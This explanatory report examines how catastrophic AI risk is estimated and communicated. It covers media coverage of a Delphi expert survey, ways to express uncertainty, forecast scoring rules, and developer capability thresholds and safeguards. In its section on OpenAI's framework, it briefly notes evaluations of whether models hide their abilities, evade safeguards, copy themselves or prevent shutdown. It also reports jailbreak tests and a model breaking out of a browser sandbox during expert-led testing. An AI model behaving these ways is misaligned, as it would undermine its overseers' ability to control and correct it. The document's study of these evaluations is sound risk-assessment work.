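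In the study's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), co-author Neil Thompson says risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison supports taking the risks seriously, but the scope differs. The frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite are American guidelines for dams, and a limit for one dam does not translate directly into a limit for the worldwide harm from a broad category of AI risk. Scope also mattered in the earlier example, where applying the limits led to different results once the analyst split ransomware in two.

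#### Why the percentages do not add up

The press release warns against combining the chances of catastrophe for different risks, because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. If terrorists made a deadly virus with an AI model that its developer had rushed to release, the disaster could fall under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, so a sum would include it three times. A reader who added the chances for the five risks with the highest severity scores would get 89.9% and might conclude that a catastrophe by 2030 is almost certain.

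The 89.9% sum is the expected number of categories that end in catastrophe, about 0.9 out of five. It could mean a 22.5% chance of a disaster that belongs to four categories and a 77.5% chance of no catastrophe, or a much higher chance of a disaster that belongs to only one category. Different groups of experts rated different risks, so the sum does not represent any single group's view.

#### How a million deaths became the definition

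The rubric's catastrophic tier covers ten kinds of harm, but summaries list only a few. The study's abstract gives a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as examples, using "e.g.". The executive summary uses "i.e.", which presents them as a definition, and adds intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* and IDM both include deaths, financial losses and harm to society. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reduces the definition to mass casualties or losses above $100 billion.

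Other articles mention deaths first. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", and gives the fuller definition later. The summary of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) mentions harm to humanity or a million deaths, but not financial losses.

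A reader told only about millions of deaths would not guess that five years of cybercrime losses could also count as catastrophic. The survey did not ask experts to divide the catastrophic tier among its ten kinds of harm, so the chance of a million deaths within the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could be anywhere from close to zero to the full 21.5%. For power centralisation, many experts may have pictured permanent authoritarian rule rather than mass death.

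Even the full financial definition is open to interpretation, because the rubric describes the catastrophic tier as "economic collapse" but gives a range that starts at $100 billion. That is about 0.1% of the world's annual output, which few people would call a collapse. TechTarget follows the wording and describes the tier as "major global economic disruption", while outlets that quote the dollar figure imply a much lower threshold.

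#### Shares of experts and lists of five

According to the headline in International Business Times, one in five scientists thinks AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The headline presents an average probability as a share of people. It also misstates what the experts estimated, which was the harm that such capabilities would cause, not whether AI would develop them.

Axios lists the five risks with the highest average severity scores as those with the greatest potential for catastrophe, but ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe gives a different order. AI misalignment, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%, both had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, which is on the list, but their average scores were too low for them to be included.

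The article adds that the chances of harm stayed above 10% with mitigations, which readers could easily take to apply to all five risks. Five risks did stay above 10%, but they no longer included competitive dynamics, which fell to 7%, or false information. Two others took their place: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

A more accurate sentence would still fit in a news story: "On average, experts in the field saw about a one-in-five chance that by 2030 dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a total surveillance state."

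## Confidence in the probabilities and tests against events

Readers cannot tell from a probability alone how much evidence supports it. Experts could arrive at a one-in-five chance of catastrophe by counting hundreds of cases or by guessing.

### Two ways to reach 5%

Suppose a fire insurer has records of 200 warehouse fires, 10 of which were catastrophic on its own scale. It puts the chance that the next fire will be catastrophic at 5%. An engineer rating AI-assisted attacks on water supplies has no past cases to count, so she thinks through how such an attack might unfold and also estimates a 5% chance that it would be catastrophic.

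One more catastrophe should raise the insurer's estimate only slightly and the engineer's a great deal, just as new evidence should affect the commuter's and the visitor's estimates for the same bus by different amounts.

Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, write a probability as P(A | K), where A is the event and K is the assessor's background knowledge. P(A | K) can be 5% whether K includes reliable models and plenty of data or neither. Most assessors pass their results to officials who don't know what K contains, so Flage and colleagues want assessors to describe K as well as give the probability.

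An assessor can do this with a range for each tier, a distribution over the probabilities themselves, or a verbal rating of the evidence.

### A range for each tier

Suppose the engineer's best estimates for an attack are 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. She is unsure of them, so she gives ranges:

- negligible: 10–30%
- minor: 20–40%
- substantial: 20–40%
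- severe: 10–25%
- catastrophic: 1–50%

The first four tiers have at least 60% between them, which leaves at most 40% for catastrophe, so the 50% is impossible. Ranges are consistent only if every tier can reach both ends of its range while the total stays at 100%:

- the highest value for a tier plus the lowest values for all the others must be at most 100%
- the lowest value for a tier plus the highest values for all the others must be at least 100%

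The probabilities a reader picks from the ranges also have to add up to 100%. The tops of the ranges add up to 175%, even with the last one corrected to 40%.

Separate ranges can also lose information. The engineer's lowest values imply that severe or worse harm has a probability of at least 11%. She may be confident that the probability is at least 15% but unsure only how to divide it between the two tiers. To convey that, she would have to give another range for the exceedance probability.

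Flage and colleagues doubt that ranges make an assessor's job easier. Someone who finds it arbitrary to say 30% may find it just as arbitrary to say 20–50%, and now has to choose two numbers. A range is also harder to interpret. A range of 20–50% means that the assessor considers the event more likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of five, but less likely than drawing one from an urn of two, and will not be more specific. In the experience of Flage and colleagues, assessors need a lot of training to think this way.

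Ranges work better when they follow from the evidence. If one barrier fails 60% of the time and another fails 70%, both fail at least 30% and at most 60% of the time, however their failures are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general rule. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

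### A distribution over the probabilities

A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 100%. The analyst gives each tier a weight, which can be read roughly as a number of imaginary past cases. A tier's mean probability is its weight divided by the total weight. A larger total means she is more confident in the estimates.

The table gives the engineer a total weight of 10. It gives the insurer 200, assuming that the insurer's fires were distributed the same way over the five tiers.

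| Tier | Mean | Engineer's weight | Standard deviation | Insurer's weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 20% | 2 | 12.1 points | 40 | 2.8 points |
| Minor | 30% | 3 | 13.8 points | 60 | 3.2 points |
| Substantial | 30% | 3 | 13.8 points | 60 | 3.2 points |
| Severe | 15% | 1.5 | 10.8 points | 30 | 2.5 points |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 0.5 | 6.6 points | 10 | 1.5 points |

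For a mean m and total weight W, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(W + 1)). With m = 5% and W = 10, this is √(0.0475/11), or 6.6 percentage points. The standard deviation can exceed the mean because the distribution is lopsided. The engineer thinks the true chance of catastrophe is more likely than not below 2.5%, but she gives a 5% chance that it is above about 19%.

The analyst updates the distribution by adding 1 to a tier's weight each time an event falls in that tier. One catastrophe would raise the engineer's estimate to 1.5/11, or 13.6%, and the insurer's to 5.5%. Twenty events without a catastrophe would instead lower the estimates to 1.7% and 4.5%.

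An interviewer can choose the total weight by asking the engineer what probability she would give after seeing one catastrophic attack. If she would move from 5% to 10%, her total weight is 18.

Flage and colleagues mention a similar idea from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who suggested writing a poorly supported probability as 1/2 and a well-supported one as 100/200. In that notation, the engineer's 5% would be 0.5/10 and the insurer's 10/200. Flage and colleagues object that this takes two numbers, just as a range does. But one total weight covers all five tiers, so the engineer would need only one extra number, whereas ranges need a lower and an upper value for every tier.

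Using a single weight for all five tiers can be misleading. If the engineer saw 190 minor attacks, the Dirichlet formula would cut her probability of catastrophe to 0.5/200, or 0.25%. This is sensible if any of those attacks could have been catastrophic. But if the groups capable of causing a catastrophe had not yet tried, the minor attacks would be weak evidence about the top tier, and she should not use a single weight.

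### A verbal rating of the evidence

The third method keeps the probabilities as they are and adds a judgement about the "strength of knowledge" behind them. In the scheme that Flage and colleagues describe, knowledge is weak if any of these is true:

- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree
- nobody understands the process well, or the models predict poorly

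Knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate. Knowledge between weak and strong counts as medium. By these criteria, the Delphi panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities rests on weak knowledge, because the experts disagreed sharply and had no record of such catastrophes.

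Assessors also check whether changing a doubtful assumption would change the result, since the assumption deserves attention only if it would. For example, if a safety study of a chemical plant assumes that leaking gas ignites at once, they can recalculate the expected deaths with a 30-second delay.

A weak rating does not mean that the assessors did poor work. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a careful assessment of a subject with little data would get a weak rating, while a careless assessment with better data might not.

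In *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects for risk characterization*, Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked risk analysts which ways of describing a risk they preferred and found most informative, trustworthy and justified. Wilson and colleagues cite this work as evidence of some consensus that it is better to accompany probabilities with strength-of-knowledge ratings than with other statements of uncertainty. The study covers analysts' views, and the ratings might not help officials make better decisions. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate about how well the ratings work in national reports that combine many risks.

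A verbal rating is the easiest of the three to produce and the only one that includes reasons. But nobody can calculate with it, and "weak" could describe either the engineer's total weight of 10 or a total weight of 1.

### The charge of false precision

Some experts would refuse to give a probability like the engineer's 5%. Askeland, Flage and Aven (2017) report in *Moving beyond probabilities* that many security experts avoid probabilities because they believe nobody can determine meaningful ones.

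Some philosophers argue that precise probabilities can be irrational. Elga (2010) disagrees with them in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but illustrates their view with a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to justify putting the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 54% rather than 18%. Isaac Levi, James Joyce and others hold that a person with such evidence should not have a precise probability, even with unlimited time and computing power. Mark Kaplan calls the opposite view "the sin of false precision".

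These philosophers represent a person's beliefs as a set of probabilities, like the opinions of a committee. Every member gives a 50% chance of heads to a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, but their answers range from 0% to 100% for a coin that nobody has tossed. Giving a single probability of 50% for each coin would hide this difference.

Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reserve "ignorance" for an even worse position, in which assessors do not know what the outcomes or mechanisms are. They argue that in this position neither a distribution nor a range means much. An example would be a way of losing control of AI that nobody has thought of.

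#### The case for a single number

Elga's argument against ranges uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, offered one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Suppose bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. If she gives the chance of rain as a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Many rules for deciding with ranges would let her refuse both bets and so give up a certain $5. She could avoid this by always using the midpoint of 45%, but then the range would make no difference to her decisions.

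The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies. At least one rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, although that rule has odd results in other cases. Other philosophers think refusing both can be reasonable.

Very wide ranges may also never narrow. If the engineer's range for a hypothesis is 0–100%, it includes certainty that the hypothesis is false and certainty that it is true. Ordinary evidence changes neither, and the updated probabilities between them still fill the whole range, so it stays at 0–100%. A range that stops short of certainty at both ends can shrink.

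#### What a single tier claims

This dispute is about what a perfectly rational person would believe, while the engineer has to decide what to publish. Flage and colleagues reject the view that probability is all anyone needs, but when knowledge is poor and has no clear structure, they still advise assessors to keep exact probabilities and describe the knowledge behind them. They advise adding ranges only where the information supports a particular range.

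The engineer would not be claiming less if she replaced the distribution with a single tier. If she means that "severe" is the most likely of five tiers, its probability must be at least 20%, since five smaller probabilities could not add up to 100%. If she means that it is the worst credible outcome, she is claiming that a catastrophe is too improbable to take seriously, which is a strong claim for someone who thinks the evidence supports no number. An official who sees only the word "severe" also cannot tell how unsure she is.

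She could also decline to rate the attacks. That would be honest, but the government would still have to divide its budget. Askeland and colleagues argue that anyone who prioritizes some security measures over others has to deal with likelihood somehow. If officials fund every rated risk first, they are treating the unrated attacks as a small risk.

The objection is stronger when an estimate has needless digits. The Delphi study reports 21.5%, but its experts disagreed so widely that "about 20%" would be just as informative. The narrow interval in the loss-of-control preprint is a worse case because it resulted from drawing every input independently and made weak evidence look strong.

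### When the extra layer changes a decision

Someone who wants to minimise the expected loss from a single event needs only the mean probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If its chance is known to be 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion. The expected loss is the same if the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, because the average of $0 and $100 billion is $50 billion.

The two cases differ if the government can learn more before it decides. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 billion and would certainly prevent the catastrophe. It is worth buying in both cases. A study that revealed the true chance would be worth nothing in the first case. In the second, it would save the government the $30 billion half the time, so it would be worth up to $15 billion.

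They also differ when the event can happen repeatedly. In ten independent events the expected number of catastrophes is 0.5 in both cases, but the chances are not the same:

- at least one catastrophe: 40% if the chance is known to be 5%, 33% if it is either 0% or 10%
- two or more: 9% if the chance is known to be 5%, 13% if it is either 0% or 10%

If all ten events share the same unknown chance of happening, uncertainty about that chance makes both no catastrophes and several catastrophes more likely. A government that could recover from one catastrophe but not two would need to know this.

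Caution is another reason to look beyond the mean. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices if people care only about their chance of winning, but a dislike of unknown odds would explain them.

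A regulator may share that dislike. If it requires 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, the insurer's warehouses pass, because their 95th percentile is about 8%. The water supplies fail because theirs is about 19%, although both have a mean of 5%. Under such a rule, whoever chose the total weight of 10 has a lot of influence over the result.

Disagreement between experts can affect even the mean. Suppose two experts agree that two barriers fail independently, but one thinks each fails a third of the time and the other thinks two-thirds. An analyst who averages their failure rates and then multiplies gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% for both barriers failing. If she multiplies each expert's rates first and then averages, she gets (1/9 + 4/9) / 2, or about 28%. With three barriers the figures are 12.5% and 16.7%. She can make this correction only if she keeps each expert's answers.

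### Scoring a forecast

None of these additions shows whether the probabilities are right. To find out, analysts have to compare forecasts with events, and they need a scoring rule to turn each comparison into a number.

A common rule for ordered categories is the ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969. For each boundary between tiers, the analyst takes the forecast probability that harm stays at or below it, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the sum over all the boundaries:

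score = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the forecast probability of tier k or a milder one, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was in one of those tiers and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

The table scores the five-year distribution for malicious software releases against an even spread of 20% per category, assuming the worst release turns out to be substantial.

| Worst harm is at most | Outcome | Forecast | Squared gap | Even spread | Squared gap |
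|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 36.8% | 0.135 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Minor | 0 | 74.1% | 0.549 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Substantial | 1 | 90.5% | 0.009 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Severe | 1 | 99.0% | 0.000 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.69 | | 0.40 |

Some researchers divide the total by the number of boundaries, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does for games. Here that would give 0.17 and 0.10.

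The score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. For a boundary with a true probability q, the expected squared gap for a forecast F is

q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F² = q(1 − q) + (F − q)²

The expected score is smallest when F equals q, so exaggerating a risk to attract attention or understating it to avoid blame makes the expected score worse.

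The ranked probability score also accounts for the order of the tiers. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) compares two forecasts for three categories when the first category occurs. Both forecasts give it 25%, but one puts the other 75% on the second category and the other puts it on the third. Two common alternatives, the Brier and logarithmic scores, rate the forecasts equally. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, is 0.56 for the forecast that favored the second category and 1.13 for the one that favored the third.

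It is less clear whether the score assumes anything about the distance between tiers. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes it as suited to categories that people can rank without measuring the gaps. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) says that it implies equal steps. In practice the score weights every boundary between tiers equally, so it has a weakness similar to that of the expected severity score.

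If a forecaster put the probability of catastrophe at 5% when it was really 1%, and took the extra four percentage points from the severe tier, her expected score would worsen by only 0.0016. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, the same error would add $40 billion to the mean loss. Analysts could give the top boundary more weight and honest forecasts would still get the best expected score, but the score would then depend almost entirely on whether a catastrophe happened.

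### Why one outcome settles little

The even spread beat the forecast in that example, although the forecast may have been exactly right. The next table shows all five possible outcomes.

| Worst harm in five years | Chance if the forecast is right | Forecast's score | Even spread's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 36.8% | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Minor | 37.3% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Substantial | 16.4% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
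| Severe | 8.5% | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Catastrophic | 1.0% | 2.48 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.79 |

A correct forecast would score better than the even spread on average, but it would score worse about 26% of the time. It would need ten or eleven independent five-year periods, or roughly half a century, to have about a 95% chance of the better total score. The even spread is also easy to outscore. Two thoughtful forecasts that differed by a few percentage points in each tier would take far longer to tell apart.

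The scorer also needs to know which tier occurred. The Delphi panel's experts interpreted the question differently, so forecasters would have to agree before the period began on a judge and on rules for adding up losses.

### Testing the catastrophic tier

Ruling out a 1% chance of catastrophe per five-year period with 95% confidence takes about 300 periods without a catastrophe. At a 1% risk, the chance of n independent periods without one is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. Ruling out a 0.1% chance would take about 3,000 periods. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which few people expect of AI.

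A catastrophe would be much more informative than a quiet period. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe in a five-year period at 1% and another puts it at 10%. One catastrophe would multiply the odds in favour of the second forecaster by 10. It would take about 24 quiet periods, or 120 years, to shift the odds as far the other way.

The Delphi study's forecasts run to 2030. The panel's figures imply a chance of between about 21.5% and 85% that at least one catastrophe happens by then, depending on how much the catastrophes overlap. If none happens, that would be only modest evidence against the forecasts, because the outcome is about 1.3 to 7 times as likely if the danger was negligible as it is under the panel's figures.

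Near misses could help test the models, but Jackson and colleagues report that few people have documented them. They also point out that waiting for enough catastrophes to test the models would defeat the models' purpose.

### Lower tiers and intermediate events

Smaller harms can test parts of a forecast much sooner. The software example expects 0.14 minor releases a year. If three happened in the first two years, the forecaster would have strong grounds to raise that rate, because the chance of three or more at the forecast rate is only 0.3%. But she would have learned little about the share of releases that end in catastrophe. She could extend the pattern of small losses to large ones only by assuming that the same process produces both.

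Tests of single barriers provide evidence closer to the top tier. In the bowtie for software releases, a catastrophe requires early detection to fail, the patch to be late and critical networks to stay connected. Disconnection has a 10% failure rate. Banks and power companies could practise disconnecting, and 29 drills without a failure would exclude a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence.

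Experiments can check other steps in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's figures with results from studies that measure how much novice hackers gain from unrestricted access to an AI model. They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that change the result most. Researchers can use it to decide which barrier to study first, but it doesn't show that the risk model is correct.

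Testing barriers separately cannot show whether they fail together. In the earlier example with expert attackers, each barrier's average failure rate stayed the same, but the chance of catastrophe rose from 1% to 3.7%. Testing each barrier on its own would give the same results in both cases, no matter how many attackers the testers drew at random.

Testing all three barriers against the same expert team would show whether they fail independently. If experts got past all three 34% of the time, ten exercises on a copy of the networks would have a 98% chance of producing at least one complete failure. If the barriers failed independently at their average rates, the chance would be about 10%. The exercises would not measure how much damage follows once banks and power companies have lost their networks, so whether a complete failure would lead to a $1 trillion loss would still be a matter of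 judgement.

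## Severity ratings for AI misuse and loss of control

AI developers seldom estimate how much harm a new model will do when they rate its danger. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. Developers compare those measurements with capability thresholds, the levels of AI capability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. But the harm also depends on who would misuse the model, what they would attack and how well the defences would hold.

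### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk in April 2025 and now asks only whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical". It also began studying whether models can hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent shutdown, all of which matter for loss of control.

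"Critical" sounds like a severity tier, as it is in the British military matrix. At OpenAI, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

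Neither condition mentions deaths or money, so a model rated High could do much more harm if criminals used it than a Critical model that nobody misused.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of strong test results. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

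This rating was precautionary because OpenAI tightened its controls before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence OpenAI had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so staff built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

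The company released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the Critical rating and describes the safeguards, which OpenAI considered strong enough for release. The rating is compatible with the release decision because it covers what Astra can do, while the decision concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. None of the three announcements gives a probability of harm.

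A formula from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, helps to separate the two:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The table applies it to a model with a similar history, using invented figures for one year.

| | Early tests | After more tests | After new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 40% | 98% | 98% |
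| Attackers get past the safeguards | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Severe harm or worse follows | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance | 0.20% | 0.49% | 0.10% |

Further tests more than double the estimated risk, but the new safeguards then cut it to half its initial level. The capability rating goes from "cannot rule out" to Critical and stays there.

OpenAI published some evidence about its safeguards. In a set of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate is per request, not per attacker, so it doesn't belong in the second row of the table.

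Comparing ratings from different developers is even harder. Suppose another company rates the overall risk from one model as "very low" and from its successor as "low". If those ratings describe the risk after safeguards, readers cannot compare them with a Critical rating for capability. Even the change from "very low" to "low" is ambiguous, because the new model may be more capable, its safeguards may be weaker, or the assessors may be less sure of their conclusions. If the company has also started to count more kinds of harm, the two ratings do not measure the same thing.

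### What the European code accepts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can either follow a voluntary code to meet this duty or show in some other way that they comply. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

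The code calls for estimates of both likelihood and severity. According to a summary by Validaitor, a company that sells AI compliance tools, developers can express these estimates in formats such as risk matrices or probability distributions. A distribution over severity tiers would therefore be acceptable but not required.

The code might still push developers towards better estimates. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), often calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a developer can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with a simpler method. A company that "cannot rule out" a danger would not qualify for that exception. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling and that experts disagree on what it is. They add that California's SB 53 and AI companies' commitments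 at a summit in Seoul also leave the method largely unspecified.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's approach to legal duties such as these and covers both cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". A developer that reported only on severe harm would leave out the lower tiers, where most of the evidence is.

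### Bands of harm and likelihood

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a method that is closer to a probability distribution. They adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, into a workbook for AI assessors. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step to harm. They then choose a harm level and a likelihood band.

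| Harm level | Deaths, at least | Losses, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

A disaster that killed two million people would be "devastating" on this scale, two levels below near-extinction, whereas the Delphi study put both in its catastrophic tier.

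The limits for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two) and rounding the results:

- 21, rounded to 20
- 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700
- 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000

The levels therefore get wider as harm increases. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this design because damage from AI can spread from one part of society to another. They then matched the other kinds of harm to the deaths, but some of the results are odd. Four of the six levels imply $10 million per death, but level 4 implies $1 million. The unemployment scale must contain a mistake, because level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work and level 5 starts at 15,000.

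Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The highest runs from 10% to 100%, the next from 1% to 10%, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. The last band is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, so a chance of 1 in a billion falls in no band. With bands, assessors don't have to choose between 2% and 3% when they have no evidence to settle it.

Assessors can give one scenario several pairs of harm and likelihood. The table shows such pairs for a hypothetical attack on power grids over five years, with the risk level from 0 to 9 that the workbook assigns to each.

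| Harm level | Likelihood over five years | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Tragic | 1–10% | 5 |
| Severe | 0.1–1% | 5 |
| Devastating | 0.01–0.1% | 5 |
| Extreme | 0.001–0.01% | 6 |
| Globally catastrophic | 0.0001–0.001% | 7 |

This is almost a distribution over tiers. But the summary keeps only the highest risk level for each group of scenarios, which is 7 here. The workbook also assigns a 7 to a 10% or greater chance of at least 700 deaths. A government would prepare very differently for a disaster it expects within a few decades than for a one-in-a-million chance of losing half a billion people.

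Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest level so that milder scenarios do not dilute the worst one. They also warn that a single number for a whole system loses critical information. Their workbook records the number of scenarios in every cell and the reasoning behind each.

When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasons and then use the highest estimate that remains. This protects against understating a risk, but it also makes the rating depend on the size of the team. Suppose each assessor has a 25% chance of choosing a band that is too high. If five assessors work independently, the chance that at least one does so is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). Discussion should remove some of these errors, but probably not all.

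The workbook was an early version when the paper came out, and its first users had only begun to test it. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that another team might not reproduce its risk levels exactly, and they want research into whether error bars would be practical.

### What a distribution would add

A rating of "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% or a 60% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A probability distribution over severity tiers can show how much doubt lies behind that rating only if the developer separates doubt about the model from doubt about the harm.

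Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 2% if a model has the capability and 0.2% if it does not:

- with a 5% chance that it has the capability: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%
- with a 60% chance that it has the capability: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 0.2% = 1.28%

Someone who reads only "0.29%" cannot tell whether the model probably lacks the capability or has it but is well guarded. To make this clear, the developer would have to publish the probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold, along with two distributions over the severity tiers, one if it has and one if it hasn't. A government could then update the estimate without the developer's help when new tests showed whether the model had crossed the threshold.

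Distributions can also show disagreement among experts if the developer publishes each expert's answer separately. OpenAI based its August conclusion partly on expert assessments, but a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether any expert dissented.

Agreement among a company's own staff would be weak evidence, because they have seen the same tests and read the same papers. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may share gaps in their knowledge. Outside reviewers would be a better check. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra, and such groups could publish their own distributions next to the developer's.

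The strongest reason to publish a distribution is that readers can apply their own risk tolerance. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. A government might accept less risk than OpenAI does, but it cannot tell from that decision whether the remaining risk is below its own limit. Touzet and colleagues describe a system that needs probabilities, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that they set in advance.

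A regulator would also need to limit the total risk from all developers. If five developers each release a model with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2.5% a year. To keep the total below 1%, the regulator would have to divide that 1% among the developers, which would leave little for any that arrived later.

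### Unsupported numbers, incentives and triggers

#### Numbers without evidence

The dispute about false precision is especially relevant to AI, where the top tier has the least evidence. Wide probability bands partly answer the objection, since assessors don't have to justify choosing 0.29% over 0.31%. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people have trouble telling small probabilities apart. An assessor may not know whether the chance of a disaster that would kill 500 million people is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

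They reply that the size of the harm can justify action even if the probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The expected number of deaths is 50,000 at the higher probability and 500 at the lower, and neither is negligible. This is a good reason to act, but it does not determine how much to spend. A government that would spend up to $10 million to prevent one death should spend up to $500 billion in the first case and $5 billion in the second. Estimates this far apart can justify a cheap safeguard, but an expensive one needs better evidence.

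#### Incentives to understate the top tier

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to report a 0.9% chance of catastrophe if the limit is 1%. Showing from observed events that the true figure was 1.5% would take hundreds of years. Capability ratings are easier to check, because outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test of whether it can break out of a browser.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that badly aligned incentives could seriously damage the quality of an assessment. Their rule of using the highest estimate helps only if at least one assessor feels free to give a high number.

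A single severity tier is no better than probabilities over tiers at preventing a company from understating risk. The company could call a risk "severe" rather than "catastrophic" without having to defend any probability. Requiring it to publish the probability of each step would leave less room for understatement. If it claimed that only 2% of attackers would get past its safeguards, independent testers could imitate attackers and find out within weeks whether the figure is plausible. They could not check the last step, from a successful attack to a catastrophe, in the same way, so assessors who do not work for the developer matter most for that estimate.

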